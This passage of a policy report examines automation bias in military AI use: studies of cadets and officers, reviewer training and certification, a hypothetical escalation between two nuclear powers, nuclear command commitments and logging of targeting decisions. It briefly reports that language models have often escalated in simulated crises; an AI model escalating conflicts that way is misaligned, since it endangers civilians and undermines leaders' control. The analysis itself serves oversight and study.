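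The curve suggests that a one-hour introduction to AI could make staff more gullible by moving them from the cautious end to the middle. But the researchers compared different people rather than training anyone, so this is only a possibility. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also the least certain, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. And changing an answer is an error only if the advice was wrong. The share of changes that were improvements is a better sign of good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70%.

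Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer by eye.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
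| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets therefore followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

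The researchers interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. That row is hard to interpret. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The number of rounds fits this explanation, because 702 people with five easier rounds each, 45% of them with AI advice, makes about 1,580. The result on automation bias does not have this problem, because it includes only people who switched.

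The study also does not show that West Point's teaching made the difference. The academy selects its students, the cadets were better at the task to begin with, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Being a cadet still predicted who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, none of which predicted it. This means something about the cadets helped that the survey's measure of AI knowledge did not capture. The experiment could not detect omission errors, since people could change an answer only after receiving advice. The aircraft were hypothetical, and nobody was tired, frightened or answerable for a death. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

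### What senior officers trust

The people who will approve strikes and plans are older than cadets. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a hypothetical AI technology used in a war against an equal opponent and rated their trust in the technology. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including precision, autonomy, deaths, regulation and which other country used the technology.

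On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and lower when the machine was fully autonomous (0.59) or people operated it manually. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest. Regulation raised trust, but adoption by China or Russia made no difference.

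Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a follow-up survey of nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A headquarters could easily have a sceptical colonel and a trusting lieutenant using the same system, and the same lecture would not help both.

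These surveys record attitudes, and the officers never used a system. The National Academies separates trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and notes that the two are often weakly correlated. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. A questionnaire at the end of a course is therefore a poor test of the training. Trainers have to watch what officers do when a system's recommendations are right and when they are wrong.

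### Learning judgement by doing the analysis

An intelligence lieutenant who searches satellite images by hand finds few launchers in a day, but she learns what a farm track looks like after rain, how crews hide vehicles and which sources exaggerate. Five years later, as a captain reviewing the software's detections, she relies on that knowledge. If software does the searching from her first week, she may reach the same post without it. This differs from what psychologists call deskilling, the loss of a skill through automation, because she would never have acquired the skill.

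Nobody will notice this quickly, because today's senior officers learned their jobs before the software arrived. They may think the staff checks the AI's work well, when it is the senior officers themselves who can check it.

The evidence on handing over thinking to AI comes mostly from classrooms. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but, after losing access to it, scored 17% worse on exams than peers who had never used it. We cannot assume the same figure applies to officers, whose judgement develops over years, but the pattern is a warning to any school that grades planning exercises done with AI. A staff that relies on AI can also lose the habit of debating decisions. Writing for the Modern War Institute, US Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes a NASA experiment in which flight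 crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, the crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists followed wrong information, and they talked less with one another before deciding.

The skills to protect are those that people need to check the software or to keep working without it. Commanders don't need officers to be good at retyping coordinates quickly or formatting slides, so those skills can disappear.

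| Skill | Why people still need it | Practice without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images and intercepts | To recognise a false detection | Search one sector by hand, then compare with the software |
| Mission analysis | To notice what a summary leaves out | Write one from the original documents each quarter |
| Estimating civilian harm | To doubt a figure that is far too low | Record an estimate before seeing the software's |
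| Devising courses of action | To think of a plan the software did not offer | Sketch one option before asking for others |
| Setting priorities by hand | To keep fighting if the software fails | Run part of an exercise with a much shorter target list |

Practice takes time that the software was supposed to save. If 40 analysts each spend two hours a week searching by hand, the headquarters loses 80 hours a week, or the work of two full-time analysts. It can recover some of that time by making the practice useful. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, Australian gunners let a computer calculate their firing data but must verify it independently against maps and safety traces before they fire. The manual work catches errors and maintains the gunners' skill.

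### A training programme

Training starts with the known failures of the system the staff will use, such as confusing clinics with command posts. Testers explain each failure and show examples. Trainees also learn how often the system's alerts are correct in the area where they will work. This training takes about a day and has little effect on its own.

**Practice with known errors and feedback.** In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with an aid's failures helps more than a warning alone. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All were told that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also twice failed to raise an alarm during training, and an experimenter gave feedback on the faults they had detected. When the aid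 later missed a fault in the test, 80% of those who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised.

The aid then gave a false diagnosis, a type of failure that nobody had practised. About 74% of the participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings needed to show it was wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practising with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent. Trainers therefore need to have staff practise with each type of failure. For a targeting staff, these would include a false detection, a missed launcher, an outdated record and a casualty estimate that is far too low.

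Trainees should also work through long runs of cases in which errors are rare. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has only practised on cases where a third of the recommendations are wrong will get bored on the job, where errors are rarer, or be so suspicious that she rejects good targets.

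Staffs should train with the AI switched off and with the AI giving wrong output, which Hay compares to navigating with map and compass when GPS fails. With the software off, a small staff cannot process every target, so the exercise should test whether they can choose the few that matter. Wrong output is harder to handle than none. The exercise controllers might feed the system twelve-hour-old images without warning and record how long anyone takes to notice. Hay also wants the Army to study staffs under fatigue and stress, because it does not yet know how automation bias will appear in combat.

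*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) proposes giving several units identical inputs and comparing what they do. One allied team may fire when the system recommends it, while another waits for a person to review the recommendation. Making this comparison in an exercise lets commanders discover such differences before combat.

**Refusing under time pressure.** In a training exercise, an officer has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike. One of the two source files will not open, and an instructor playing her superior asks over the radio why she is taking so long. The right answer is "not enough information", and she needs to practise saying it aloud before she has to say it in a war. In other runs, the evidence is complete and the launcher is about to leave, so an officer who always refuses also fails. Commanders should take part and practise accepting a refusal. Hay points out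 that an officer who follows the AI and is wrong can say she used the best tool available, while one who follows her own judgement and is wrong may look reckless. An officer who has watched her commander accept a refusal has some reason to think that refusing will not end her career.

**Certification.** *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of this kind must measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Suppose a test has 60 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. An officer who rejects everything catches all 20 errors, and one who accepts everything leaves all 40 good recommendations alone, so a test that counted only one of these would pass someone who had exercised no judgement. A headquarters could require officers to catch at least 16 errors and leave at least 36 good recommendations alone. The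 test should also include a few cases that the officer has no authority to decide, because she must also recognise which decisions belong to someone else.

At 15 minutes a case, this test takes 15 hours, and its result is still imprecise. An officer who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The certificate should therefore be provisional, and the headquarters can plant errors in her daily work to estimate her rate more precisely.

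**Refreshers after each model change.** What an officer learns about a system applies to one version of it. If an update stops the software confusing clinics with command posts but makes it worse at recognising vehicles under snow, an officer trained on the old version will reject good recommendations near clinics and accept bad ones in winter. Kreps reports that changes to Ukraine's Delta system arrived in days rather than months. No headquarters can recertify its staff every week, so a small update might need a one-page note and ten practice cases, while a new underlying model might need the full test. If the supplier cannot explain what has changed, the headquarters should treat the update as a new model.

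### What armed forces teach in 2026

West Point has one of the more extensive public programmes. Every cadet learns basic skills for working with AI, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. But its graduates start as second lieutenants, and the colonels who now approve target lists finished school long before this training began. The AI curriculum that the President ordered in June 2026 could reach more senior people. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, though it does not prescribe a course.

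| Stage | Evidence that it works | Public examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the system fails | Weak on its own, since most people who had only been warned missed the first silent failure | West Point's courses, the curriculum ordered in 2026 |
| Practice with errors and feedback | Good for the failure practised, from small laboratory experiments | The Australian article recommends it |
| AI off or wrong | Plausible, by analogy with other drills | Hay urges the US Army to do it |
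| Refusing under pressure | No direct test | The Cove's scripts, offered for exercises |
| Certification | Sound as measurement, but its effect on later decisions is unknown | No common standard is apparent |
| Refreshers | No direct test of how often people need them | No common standard is apparent |

The training that armed forces publicly provide is mostly the stage that achieves least by itself, though classified courses may go further. The stage with the best evidence is practice on cases where the software was wrong. It takes little extra work, because a headquarters that has tested its software already has a record of mistakes to turn into practice cases.

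According to the Australian article, multinational trials under the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States introduced an "AI officer" to supervise algorithmic decisions. Such an officer could also maintain the list of known failures and run the refresher training. However, other staff may then rely on the officer to question the AI's output, and one person cannot be on duty for every shift.

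### When the task itself is the problem

A serious objection to relying on training is that it cannot fix a job designed to be rushed. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also found that complacency, the failure to monitor a machine properly, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. On this view, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds does so because she has too many targets, not because she lacks training, and a course would mainly allow her superiors to say that they had trained her.

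More recent evidence supports part of this. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Every check in a targeting cell takes effort, and a hurried officer will skip some however well she understands the reasons for them. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results and that the effect may depend on the task.

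Practice can reduce these errors even if they "cannot be prevented" entirely. In the spacecraft simulation, it cut missed faults from 80% to 18%, even though participants had several things to do at once. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to provide such training, because they control their users' training, rules and procedures far more than a company controls its customers. But that control can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than a biased operator. They apply this to Lavender, arguing that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, better-trained reviewers would have changed little, because commanders had made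 the decision that mattered.

No course can teach officers to do a proper check in 20 seconds, but training can reveal this problem before a war. Suppose certified officers catch 80% of planted errors when they have 15 minutes and 30% when they have 90 seconds. More classroom training would waste their time, since they have already shown that they can find the errors when they have long enough. The commander should give them more time, send them fewer recommendations or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

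## Keeping decisions on war, escalation and nuclear weapons with people

Leaders can lose strategic control even if no machine ever has the authority to start a war. Software may narrow the options before leaders see them. A president who has ten minutes to choose among three options ranked by software may have no more control than an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds. Fast action by forces in the field may also commit a government before its leaders have deliberated, and each side may interpret the other's automated moves as deliberate signals.

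### Nine hours in a strait

Suppose two nuclear powers, Arden and Belmar, face each other across a strait. Both use AI decision-support systems, and both require a person to approve any attack. At 06:00 an Arden patrol boat hits a mine left over from an old war and explodes, killing eleven sailors. Nobody knows yet what caused the explosion.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 07:00 | Arden's software gives an 82% probability that Belmar attacked the boat. Its developers trained it on records of past attacks, which include few accidents. |
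| 08:00 | The software ranks twelve responses by military effect. The president's briefing shows the top three: a missile strike, a cyberattack and a blockade. Waiting for divers to examine the wreck came ninth. The president chooses the blockade. |
| 09:00 | The blockade order sets off protective measures that commanders approved years ago. Software sends submarines to sea, disperses aircraft and jams Belmar's coastal radars. |
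| 10:00 | Belmar's software matches these moves to the pattern of a coming attack and puts its probability at 90%. |
| 11:00 | Belmar's leaders move missile launchers out of their garrisons so that Arden cannot destroy them there. Some of the launchers can carry nuclear warheads. |
| 12:00 | Arden's software finds the launchers and predicts that they will be out of sight in 40 minutes. The staff ask the president to authorise a strike. |
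| 15:00 | Divers find fragments of the mine. |

At 08:00 the president believes she has chosen restraint, and she did pick the most restrained of the three options she was given. But the option of waiting was unlikely to reach her, because someone had set the software to rank options by military effect, probably months earlier and without a case like this in mind.

At 09:00 Arden's forces commit their president further than she intended. She ordered a blockade, but they also begin jamming, which she never considered because Arden's rules class it as defensive. An hour later, Belmar's analysts conclude from the timing of Arden's submarine departures that its leaders have decided to attack, although a scheduling program chose that timing. People have approved every step, yet by noon the president faces a real deadline on a choice that could start a nuclear war.

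Governments could get into this kind of trouble long before AI. In 1914, European general staffs had built their mobilisation plans around railway timetables, and mobilisation was hard to stop once it had begun. Software mainly speeds up the process. If Arden's staff had needed a day to disperse the aircraft and send out the submarines, the divers would have reported first.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, write that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. This would make narrow briefings harder to avoid, because a president who cannot read 400 reports will ask a person or an AI system to choose three options for her.

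### Research on AI and the decision to go to war

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have brought together much of the research on this subject in a project funded by the Australian government. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. A government might automate some of its defences, such as its response to a cyberattack, and the automatic response might start a conflict. Or leaders might make the decision themselves, using an AI system's forecasts and recommendations. Erskine and Miller consider more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they accept that this is still speculation. Their evidence includes reported tests of software that predicts attacks by adversaries.

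Ashley Deeks, a law professor in the project, gives an example of how automated defence could go wrong. Two countries' underwater drones meet, and one fires a warning shot that the other cannot recognise as a warning. A human captain might have understood the signal and turned away.

The project's claims about deference concern leaders who keep the final decision. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs, Erskine (2025) warns of "misplaced responsibility", in which leaders feel that the system has taken over part of their responsibility for a war. She also warns of "predicted permissibility", in which a forecast makes a war seem more clearly justified than it is. The 82% in Arden's briefing could have the second effect. International law allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and the number may make it easy to forget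 that nobody has established whether an attack occurred.

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that reliance on AI also changes the state as an institution. It disrupts chains of command, hides steps in decision-making, builds deference to the software into procedures and ties future plans to patterns in old data. Suppose a ministry gives its analysts two hours to check each forecast, then cuts this to ten minutes after a year of mostly correct forecasts. Even the most careful analysts would then have to defer to the software. Erskine and Davis predict that states that rely on AI in this way will become worse at learning from their mistakes and less responsive to criticism from other countries.

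Erskine and Miller point out that a president could also receive competing assessments from different AI systems, because the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals. They regard this as a further source of confusion, but it could also be useful. If one system estimates the probability of an attack at 82% and another at 30%, a president who sees both figures learns that the evidence is disputed. She would not learn this if an official averaged them and reported only 56%.

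The evidence for deference is stronger than the evidence for institutional decline. Experiments have shown automation bias in many settings, though not in a cabinet deciding on war. The claims about institutions rest mostly on argument and analogy, and testing them would take years of records from inside a government. They are still specific enough to be useful now, because a ministry can check whether it has shortened its reviews since it adopted the software.

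### Can better information slow a crisis?

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, researchers in the same project, are more hopeful. They argue that AI could help leaders recognise an opponent's fear. This skill, which they call "security dilemma sensibility", means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of insecurity and that one's own actions may have contributed to it. They explore the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for an attack.

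In Arden, the same software that made the crisis worse could have helped end it if a staff officer had asked it to list both countries' moves in order. The president would have seen that Belmar's launchers left their garrisons two hours after Arden began jamming Belmar's radars, which fits a frightened opponent at least as well as an aggressive one.

The philosopher Karina Vold suggests that AI could also help leaders by offsetting their fatigue and by limiting and prioritising courses of action. But the failure at 08:00 was in limiting and prioritising. Whether AI helps with this depends on who chooses the ranking criteria and whether leaders can see what the software left out.

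AI should also be compared with real leaders, who make serious errors without it. American and British leaders went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. A system that listed the weak sources behind each claim might have helped, although leaders who want a war can ignore good analysis.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any use of nuclear weapons will remain a political and military choice. This is a good reply to stories in which a computer seizes control of the missiles, but it is less reassuring in the case of Arden, whose president made a political decision at 08:00 based on an incorrect number.

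Some supporters of military AI would use it only for analysis. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Since language models have often escalated in simulated crises, staff should treat the models' accounts of an opponent's thinking as ideas to investigate. Wheeler and Holmes add that leaders build trust largely by meeting one another, which software cannot do for them.

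### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

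Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He had learned that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite pictures could not see a missile, and ground radar had not confirmed one, though any missiles might not yet have been in range. The computer had no information about American strategy or about its own short record. Petrov was not certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

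The same calculation as for launcher alerts shows why such knowledge matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000:

| Chance of an attack that night, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

The figure in the left-hand column is a political judgement that no satellite can measure. Leaders who overestimate the danger will believe almost any alarm. US-Soviet relations were very bad in September 1983 because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

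Petrov also knew that the alarm showed only a few missiles. If 1% of real attacks would begin with so few, and half of all false alarms would show so few, this should change the estimate a great deal. Even an officer who had put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100 should then lower the chance that the alarm is real from 91% to about 17%.

Many people cite Petrov's case to show that only human judgement can prevent a nuclear disaster. *AI In The Line Of Fire* cites it alongside false alarms in 1979, when American warning computers showed a training exercise as a real attack, and in 1995, when Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. All three are encouraging, but if people had judged wrongly in such a case, nobody might have survived to cite it. Petrov had trained as an engineer and later said that a different officer might have reported an attack.

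Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with known missile signatures and look for readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In 1983 either check might have exposed the error before Petrov had to decide. But developers can train such software only on tests, simulations and ordinary launches, because nobody has ever attacked with nuclear missiles. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* cautions that no model or simulation can reproduce the whole command system during a real crisis.

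### What governments have promised

Erskine and Miller find very little interest anywhere in fully automating the decision to use nuclear weapons. One argument for automating it is that an enemy that expects automatic retaliation cannot hope to prevent it by killing the leaders first. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The obvious objection to automatic retaliation is that a machine set to retaliate would also do so after a false alarm.

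On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was significant coming from two rivals, but it covers only the final decision. If an AI system reported an attack with 95% confidence and recommended a retaliation plan, and the president had six minutes to approve it, the launch would still comply with the statement because a person made the decision. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned in 2025 that people may feel less pressure about launching a nuclear weapon when AI supports the decision, which would make a launch more likely.

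| Commitment | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover warning and planning? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | Yes | No | Political statement |
| American nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | Yes | Partly, by keeping a human in the loop for "critical" actions | Policy, which a president can change |
| France and Britain | Yes | Partly, in similar words | Policy |
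| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system | Not binding |

The United States promises in its guidance to keep people involved in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warnings and advice, but the guidance permits AI to produce a warning as long as a person takes part, and it doesn't specify how much that person must check. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further by barring AI from the launch decision. Neither measure would stop a president, who alone can order an American nuclear strike, from following an AI assessment.

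The UN General Assembly addressed the earlier steps in a resolution in December 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will do this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States and Russia had voted against it in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Governments that had already promised human control over launches therefore declined to support a broader demand, although some may have objected to other parts of the text, such as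 its call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

The gap remained in late 2026. Agahi reports that in September, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The same month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons and warned about AI in command systems. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

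A ban on AI in early warning would also have a drawback. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gives leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 8 minutes to assess the warning, and forces need 7 minutes to carry out an order. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, she has 20. But if officers then need 5 minutes to check the software's assessment, she is back to 15.

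A useful agreement on early warning would regulate what governments do with AI warnings instead of banning them. For example, states could agree that no launch recommendation may depend on AI alone. Other countries would have trouble verifying this because satellites cannot observe software. However, each government would have a reason to follow the rule even if its rivals did not, because a false alarm could lead to its own destruction.

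### Safeguards and what they cost

Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* proposes adding friction to AI-assisted decisions through human review at escalation thresholds, structured delays and teams that challenge the software's recommendations. Arden could combine these measures with better briefings and a direct line to Belmar. The times below are invented, and a real government would have to measure its own in exercises.

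| Safeguard | What Arden does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Political approval for listed actions | The president decides on jamming separately from the blockade | 30 minutes per request |
| Planned pause | Nobody takes offensive action for three hours after an unexplained incident | 3 hours |
| Separate analysis | Five people study the original reports without seeing the software's estimate | 2 hours |
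| Presenting dissent | The briefing includes the best case for an accident and for waiting | 15 minutes |
| Line to the adversary | Arden explains its defensive moves and asks Belmar about the explosion | 1 hour for a message and reply |

The five would take 6 hours and 45 minutes if done one after another, or 3 hours and 45 minutes if analysts and diplomats work during the pause.

**Political approval.** The list of actions that need the president's approval should describe effects as well as weapons. "Any action that blinds an opponent's warning radar" would have covered the jamming, even though Arden's rules called it defensive. It should also include strikes on nuclear-capable launchers and command centres. The list has to be short, because 20 requests at 30 minutes each would take ten hours and the president would start approving them unread. While she decides about the jamming, Arden's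 ships are easier to find, so commanders may need to keep them farther from the coast.

A planned pause gives people time to gather evidence before acting on the software's analysis, but the divers would have needed more than three hours. Arden would have to extend the pause or use it to find evidence elsewhere. The pause must not prevent ships from defending themselves, and leaders need a written procedure for ending it early. Its main drawback is that an enemy who really had attacked would get three hours to hide its launchers or prepare a second strike. Osonde Osoba, another researcher in Erskine's project, describes a hypothetical case in which slow AI governance weakens deterrence because the state takes longer to make decisions. A government can reduce this danger by keeping the exact length of the pause secret and by having forces that can survive a first attack.

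**Separate analysis.** The five analysts might phone the harbour authority and learn that fishermen had reported a drifting mine the week before. They should report to a different official than the software team does, and finish their own estimate before comparing it with the software's. Yee-Kuang Heng, who also contributed to the project, recommends building this kind of "challenge function" into government before a crisis. The separate analysis adds no delay during the pause, but Arden has to pay skilled people to be available all year, and officials will be tempted to cut the team after a few quiet years.

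**Presenting dissent.** The briefing should explain how the software ranked the options and include at least one that it ranked low. In this case, the president would have seen that waiting came ninth because the options were ranked by military effect. This is well worth fifteen minutes, though the president will soon stop listening to an adviser who objects to everything. The analysts' strongest disagreement should appear on the first page with their names, so that she can question them.

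**Lines to adversaries.** Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Arden could use a similar line to tell Belmar that its submarines had left port for protection, but Belmar might suspect a trick, and the message would reveal something about Arden's plans. Admitting that software had ordered the move might not help either. Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. The two governments would do better to describe their automatic procedures to each other in peacetime, so that analysts on both sides know which moves can happen without a political decision.

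These safeguards would delay Arden's first response by a few hours, which would probably be acceptable because its ships could withdraw in the meantime. The real leaders need to practise using the safeguards in regular exercises. Neil Renic, a researcher on the ethics of war, recommends speeding up such exercises until participants can no longer reason about a decision or override the system, so that the government learns at what speed this happens.

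Leaders warned of a nuclear missile attack would not have time for a three-hour pause. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear strategy, proposes that governments use AI-assisted warnings only for limited purposes, such as calculating evasive manoeuvres. Arden could move its leaders to shelters on such a warning alone, but require separate analysts and a second type of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone recommends a launch. These checks might use up most of the 30 minutes, and Arden could lose missiles on the ground if the attack were real.

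Whether it can accept that loss depends on its other forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that governments must assess the risks of AI as part of their whole nuclear posture. If Arden has missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, it can wait to see whether the warning is true and still retaliate. If all its missiles are in silos that an enemy can hit, its president will feel pressure to launch on the warning, however carefully her staff have limited the software. Building submarines would give her more time than any change to the software could, but it would take years and cost billions.

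## Monitoring use and investigating errors

Even a headquarters that tests its software, designs good reviews and trains its staff can gradually lose control as reviewers work faster and the software changes. It will notice only if it keeps records. In February 2024 American forces struck targets in Iraq, and Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Asked about AI's part, Central Command said it "did not know". A command that doesn't know whether AI played a part cannot learn from the mistake or show that the software did not cause it.

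### What to record

Suppose software recommends striking the two-storey house that might be a command post or a clinic. The record of that one decision could look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Detector 4.2, installed 3 May | Whether an update introduced the error |
| Data sources and dates | Drone image from today; building-use file last checked in 2019 | Whether staff relied on an old fact |
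| Recommendation | Command post, 0.91; clinic ranked second | What the reviewer saw |
| Warnings | "Building use unverified for seven years", dismissed at 14:06 | Who ignored a warning, and when |
| Checks made | Read a patrol report; asked for a second drone pass | Whether any evidence came from outside the software |
| Time spent | Opened at 14:02, decided at 14:17 | Whether a proper check was possible |
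| Decision | Approved by the duty captain: "armed guards, no patients seen" | Who decided and why |

The relevant date for a fact is when someone last observed it. If a clerk copies a 2016 map into a new folder, the file will carry today's date even though the map is ten years old.

The system should save exactly what it displayed. Investigators cannot rely on rerunning the software, because a language model may answer differently the second time and someone may have corrected the database since. Many systems also run several programs in sequence. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes algorithms "chained together", each passing its flaws to the next. If four programs are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all four are right in only 81% of cases. Investigators who have only the final output cannot tell which program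 failed.

Software can fill in every field of the log except the checks made outside the software and the reason for the decision. If writing those takes a minute per check, our three reviewers can complete 189 checks a day instead of 200. The headquarters should keep a copy of the log where neither the unit nor the supplier can alter it. It should also encrypt that copy, because an enemy who captured it would learn which evidence convinces the staff. Even a perfect log can't show whether the captain studied a file that stayed open for 15 minutes or was away from her desk.

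### Signs that judgement is slipping

An approval rate near 100% is the most obvious warning of careless review, but it is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. Suppose tests have shown that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers approve 995 out of 1,000. They rejected five, so they caught at most five of about 50 errors. If only two recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same approval rate could reflect careful work.

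An average can hide shrinking review times. If 80% of reviews take one minute and the rest take 71 minutes, the average is still 15. It is better to track how many reviews fall below the commander's minimum, separately for day and night shifts. Reviewers may also get faster because they have improved. If times fall from 15 minutes to 8 and reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, the old minimum was probably too long.

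Planted errors are the best of these measures, as long as nobody draws strong conclusions from one bad week. If reviewers see four planted errors a day and usually catch 75% of them, they should catch about 21 of 28 in a week. They will catch 18 or fewer about one week in seven by chance. Over a month, catching only 72 of 120 instead of the expected 90 would almost never happen by chance.

Staff should take similar care when a reviewer stops refusing recommendations. Nine people share the 200 daily reviews, or about 22 each. Someone who normally refuses 4% of recommendations will refuse none on roughly two shifts in five. Ten such shifts in a row would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 times, so the staff should ask the reviewer what has changed. The recommendations may have improved, or she may have stopped trying because a superior overruled her last three refusals. In the second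 case, sending her on a course would not address the cause. The commander should therefore see how often seniors overrule refusals alongside the refusals.

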